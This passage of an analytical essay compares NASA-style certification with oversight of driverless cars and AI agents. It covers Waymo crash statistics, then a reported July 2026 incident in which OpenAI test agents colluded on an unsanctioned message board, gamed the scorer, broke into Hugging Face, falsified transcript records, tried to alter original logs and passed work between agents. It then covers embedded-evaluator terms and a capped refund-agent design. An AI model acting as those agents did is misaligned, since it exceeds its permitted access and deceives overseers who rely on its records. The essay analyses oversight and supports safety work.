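The cars had stopped partly because they were waiting for responses from Waymo's remote assistants. These assistants view a car's camera images and answer its queries, but the car does the driving and decides how to proceed. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sometimes requested confirmation first, and the sudden rise in requests created a backlog.

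To see how a backlog like that can form, suppose a company has 500 cars and 20 assistants, and each answer takes 30 seconds. If each car asks one question an hour at a random time, about four assistants are busy on average. If all 500 ask at once, the last car waits 12 and a half minutes for its answer. Enough assistants to handle independent problems may be too few when many cars have the same problem at once, just as three identical computers can all fail from the same fault.

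#### What millions of miles can show

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own count, which covers 127 million miles up to September 2025, shows about 90 percent fewer serious crashes. The human figures include an estimate of crashes that drivers never reported, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

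Crew Dragon flies far too rarely to produce evidence like this. A fleet of driverless cars passes through thousands of junctions every hour, and minor crashes are common enough to count. If human drivers would have had 200 injury crashes over the same distance and the driverless cars had 40, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, because a count of 40 normally varies by only about six up or down.

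Even this many miles provides weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a company would need 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars had a lower death rate. The cars' software also changes between releases, so a total over several years combines the records of different controllers, and the newest has driven only some of the miles.

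Driverless cars can also have a good average safety record and still have a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall for about 3,000 cars after some illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened a case.

In both examples, the regulator acted after the event. Under federal law, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government can demand a recall if it finds a defect. California also requires a permit before a company can run driverless cars on public roads. Its power to grant and suspend these permits is the closest match to NASA's power over a capsule. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the 2023 crash, saying in part that the company had withheld video of the pedestrian being dragged. General Motors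 stopped funding the taxi service about a year later.

### Software agents

#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, examines what the agents did. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarizes the main findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test. The attack grew out of that effort, and about 700 agents took part. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

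OpenAI had a stated domain for these agents, in which each would work alone on its own task, but that domain was mainly an intention. A capsule remains bound by orbital physics however badly its controller behaves, while an agent with access to a computer may find routes that nobody listed when setting its task. An ordinary office agent has an even wider domain, because a single email or web page can introduce a situation its developers never considered.

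Stopping an agent is technically easy if its operators still control the computer it runs on. Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for a way to stop high-risk systems safely, but stopping an agent does not undo its earlier actions, which may include sending a message, deleting a file or copying someone's data. In the July incident, one agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget, so stopping only the first would not have ended the work. When a capsule holds, the danger stops growing, but an agent's operators may have to find out what it has done before they know whether stopping it was enough.

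#### Too much for anyone to read

The time available is also shorter than it looks. The activity that METR examined lasted from 7 to 13 July, far longer than a crew has at 20 metres, but a person could use that time only after noticing the activity. More than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of the first message.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A statement reproduced by the research blog beSpacific (2026) says that three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. If all three had spent eight hours a day reading only messages, they would have had about seven seconds for each and no time for the roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Reviewers at this scale have to rely on searches, samples and other AI models, all of which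 can miss things.

In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had also falsified part of the record by deliberately making a command appear to return something it had not. Greenblatt reports that these falsifications were all easily noticed tests, and that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the original source of the transcripts, although some tried.

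That last finding is encouraging and closely fits NASA's idea of independence. The agents could tamper with the logs they could reach, but the original records out of their reach survived. A faulty docking network may produce misleading data, but it does not try to edit the flight recorder. An agent might, so people need to keep its stop control, permissions and records where it cannot change them.

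The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or how it planned to fix the problems. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but that was also out of scope. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. NASA has a similar reason for following a spacecraft's design for years instead of waiting for the finished capsule.

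After the incident, METR called for companies to log such events systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies. Starliner's misdiagnosed thruster shutdowns are a good argument for METR's proposal.

### What outside assessors can see, publish and block

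In autumn 2026, AI companies began to offer outsiders something like NASA's insight into its contractors, but not its power to refuse a flight.

#### Anthropic

The AI developer Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like" and says the company can't publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic can require redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

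Those redactions can matter a lot. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

An earlier case shows what publication can achieve. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR reviewed the argument after the model had been released,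 whereas NASA can reject an inadequate closure notice before a flight.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is hard to answer, but access is still useful without authority, and NASA's authority over Starliner did little good when the agency didn't know enough about the vehicle.

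Who pays the evaluator is a separate difficulty. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

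#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets them out unusually clearly for one of the four, a nonprofit research lab:

- Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides.
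- OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

The third condition is the most restrictive, because the July incident mainly involved an internal model. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

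Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms of the pilot, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access.

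#### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation.

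In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, so the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. The companies only "aim" to hold the board committee's review by the January date, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

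| | Can see | Can publish | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, for a crew capsule | What the contract provides, including hazard reports and test evidence | Its findings, though trade secrets and export law limit the detail | Certification and every flight |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can | Its conclusions, with redactions | Nothing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | Results on released models, with redactions | Nothing |
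| Auditors under the accord | No stated minimum | No stated duty | Nothing, but they report to a board committee |

The US government has no general power to meet the condition in the last column for AI models. An order that President Trump signed earlier in 2026 lets companies offer security agencies an early look at their most capable systems but gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the underlying problem: embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

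### Does the comparison mislead?

NASA's method of adding backups and estimating failure rates may well not work for software agents, because it assumes that failures are accidents. An agent that is trying to get past an obstacle may search for the one weakness in its monitor, and stopping 10,000 ordinary errors does not show that a monitor can withstand such a search. When agents communicate, an agent that finds a weakness can also share it with all the others within hours, and no value of β (the fraction of failures that affect redundant units together) measured in earlier tests would account for that.

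NASA also had unusual bargaining power. It was paying for the flights and its own astronauts were aboard, so it could decline to fly. A general model has millions of users, and no single customer can keep it off the market. On this view, a table that compares docking with software agents makes an unsolved problem look as if only a few conditions remain to be met.

The reply is that nobody has to certify "an agent" in general, any more than NASA certified Crew Dragon for every possible mission. A company can certify one narrow use. Suppose that a shop wants an agent to handle refunds:

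- **Domain.** The agent reads one order and the customer's message, then proposes a refund of up to $100. It has no other tools.
- **Safe state.** Ordinary software holds each refund for 24 hours. If someone cancels it, a customer has to wait, but no money has moved.
- **Time.** Staff have a day to act.
- **Independent override.** A separate program holds the payment credentials and enforces the cap. A manager can freeze it without sending anything through the agent.
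- **Outside refusal.** The shop's bank won't connect the system until it has seen the test results.

Staff still can't read all 2,000 refunds a day, but they can check a random sample. If 1 percent of the refunds are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample could easily miss a single very bad decision, so the cap matters. Even if a customer's message tricked the agent into approving every request, the cap would limit the day's refunds to $200,000, and the shop could cancel them before the money went out.

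This design gives up the ability to use any program and deal with whatever comes up, which is why many people want agents. A company whose rivals offer such agents may not accept one limited to refunds. The reply also depends on the agent being unable to get past the boundary. OpenAI's agents were in separate environments too, and they found a way to communicate. So the shop would need to test the payment program against both ordinary mistakes and a capable agent trying to break it, and the bank would need to see the attempts that succeeded.
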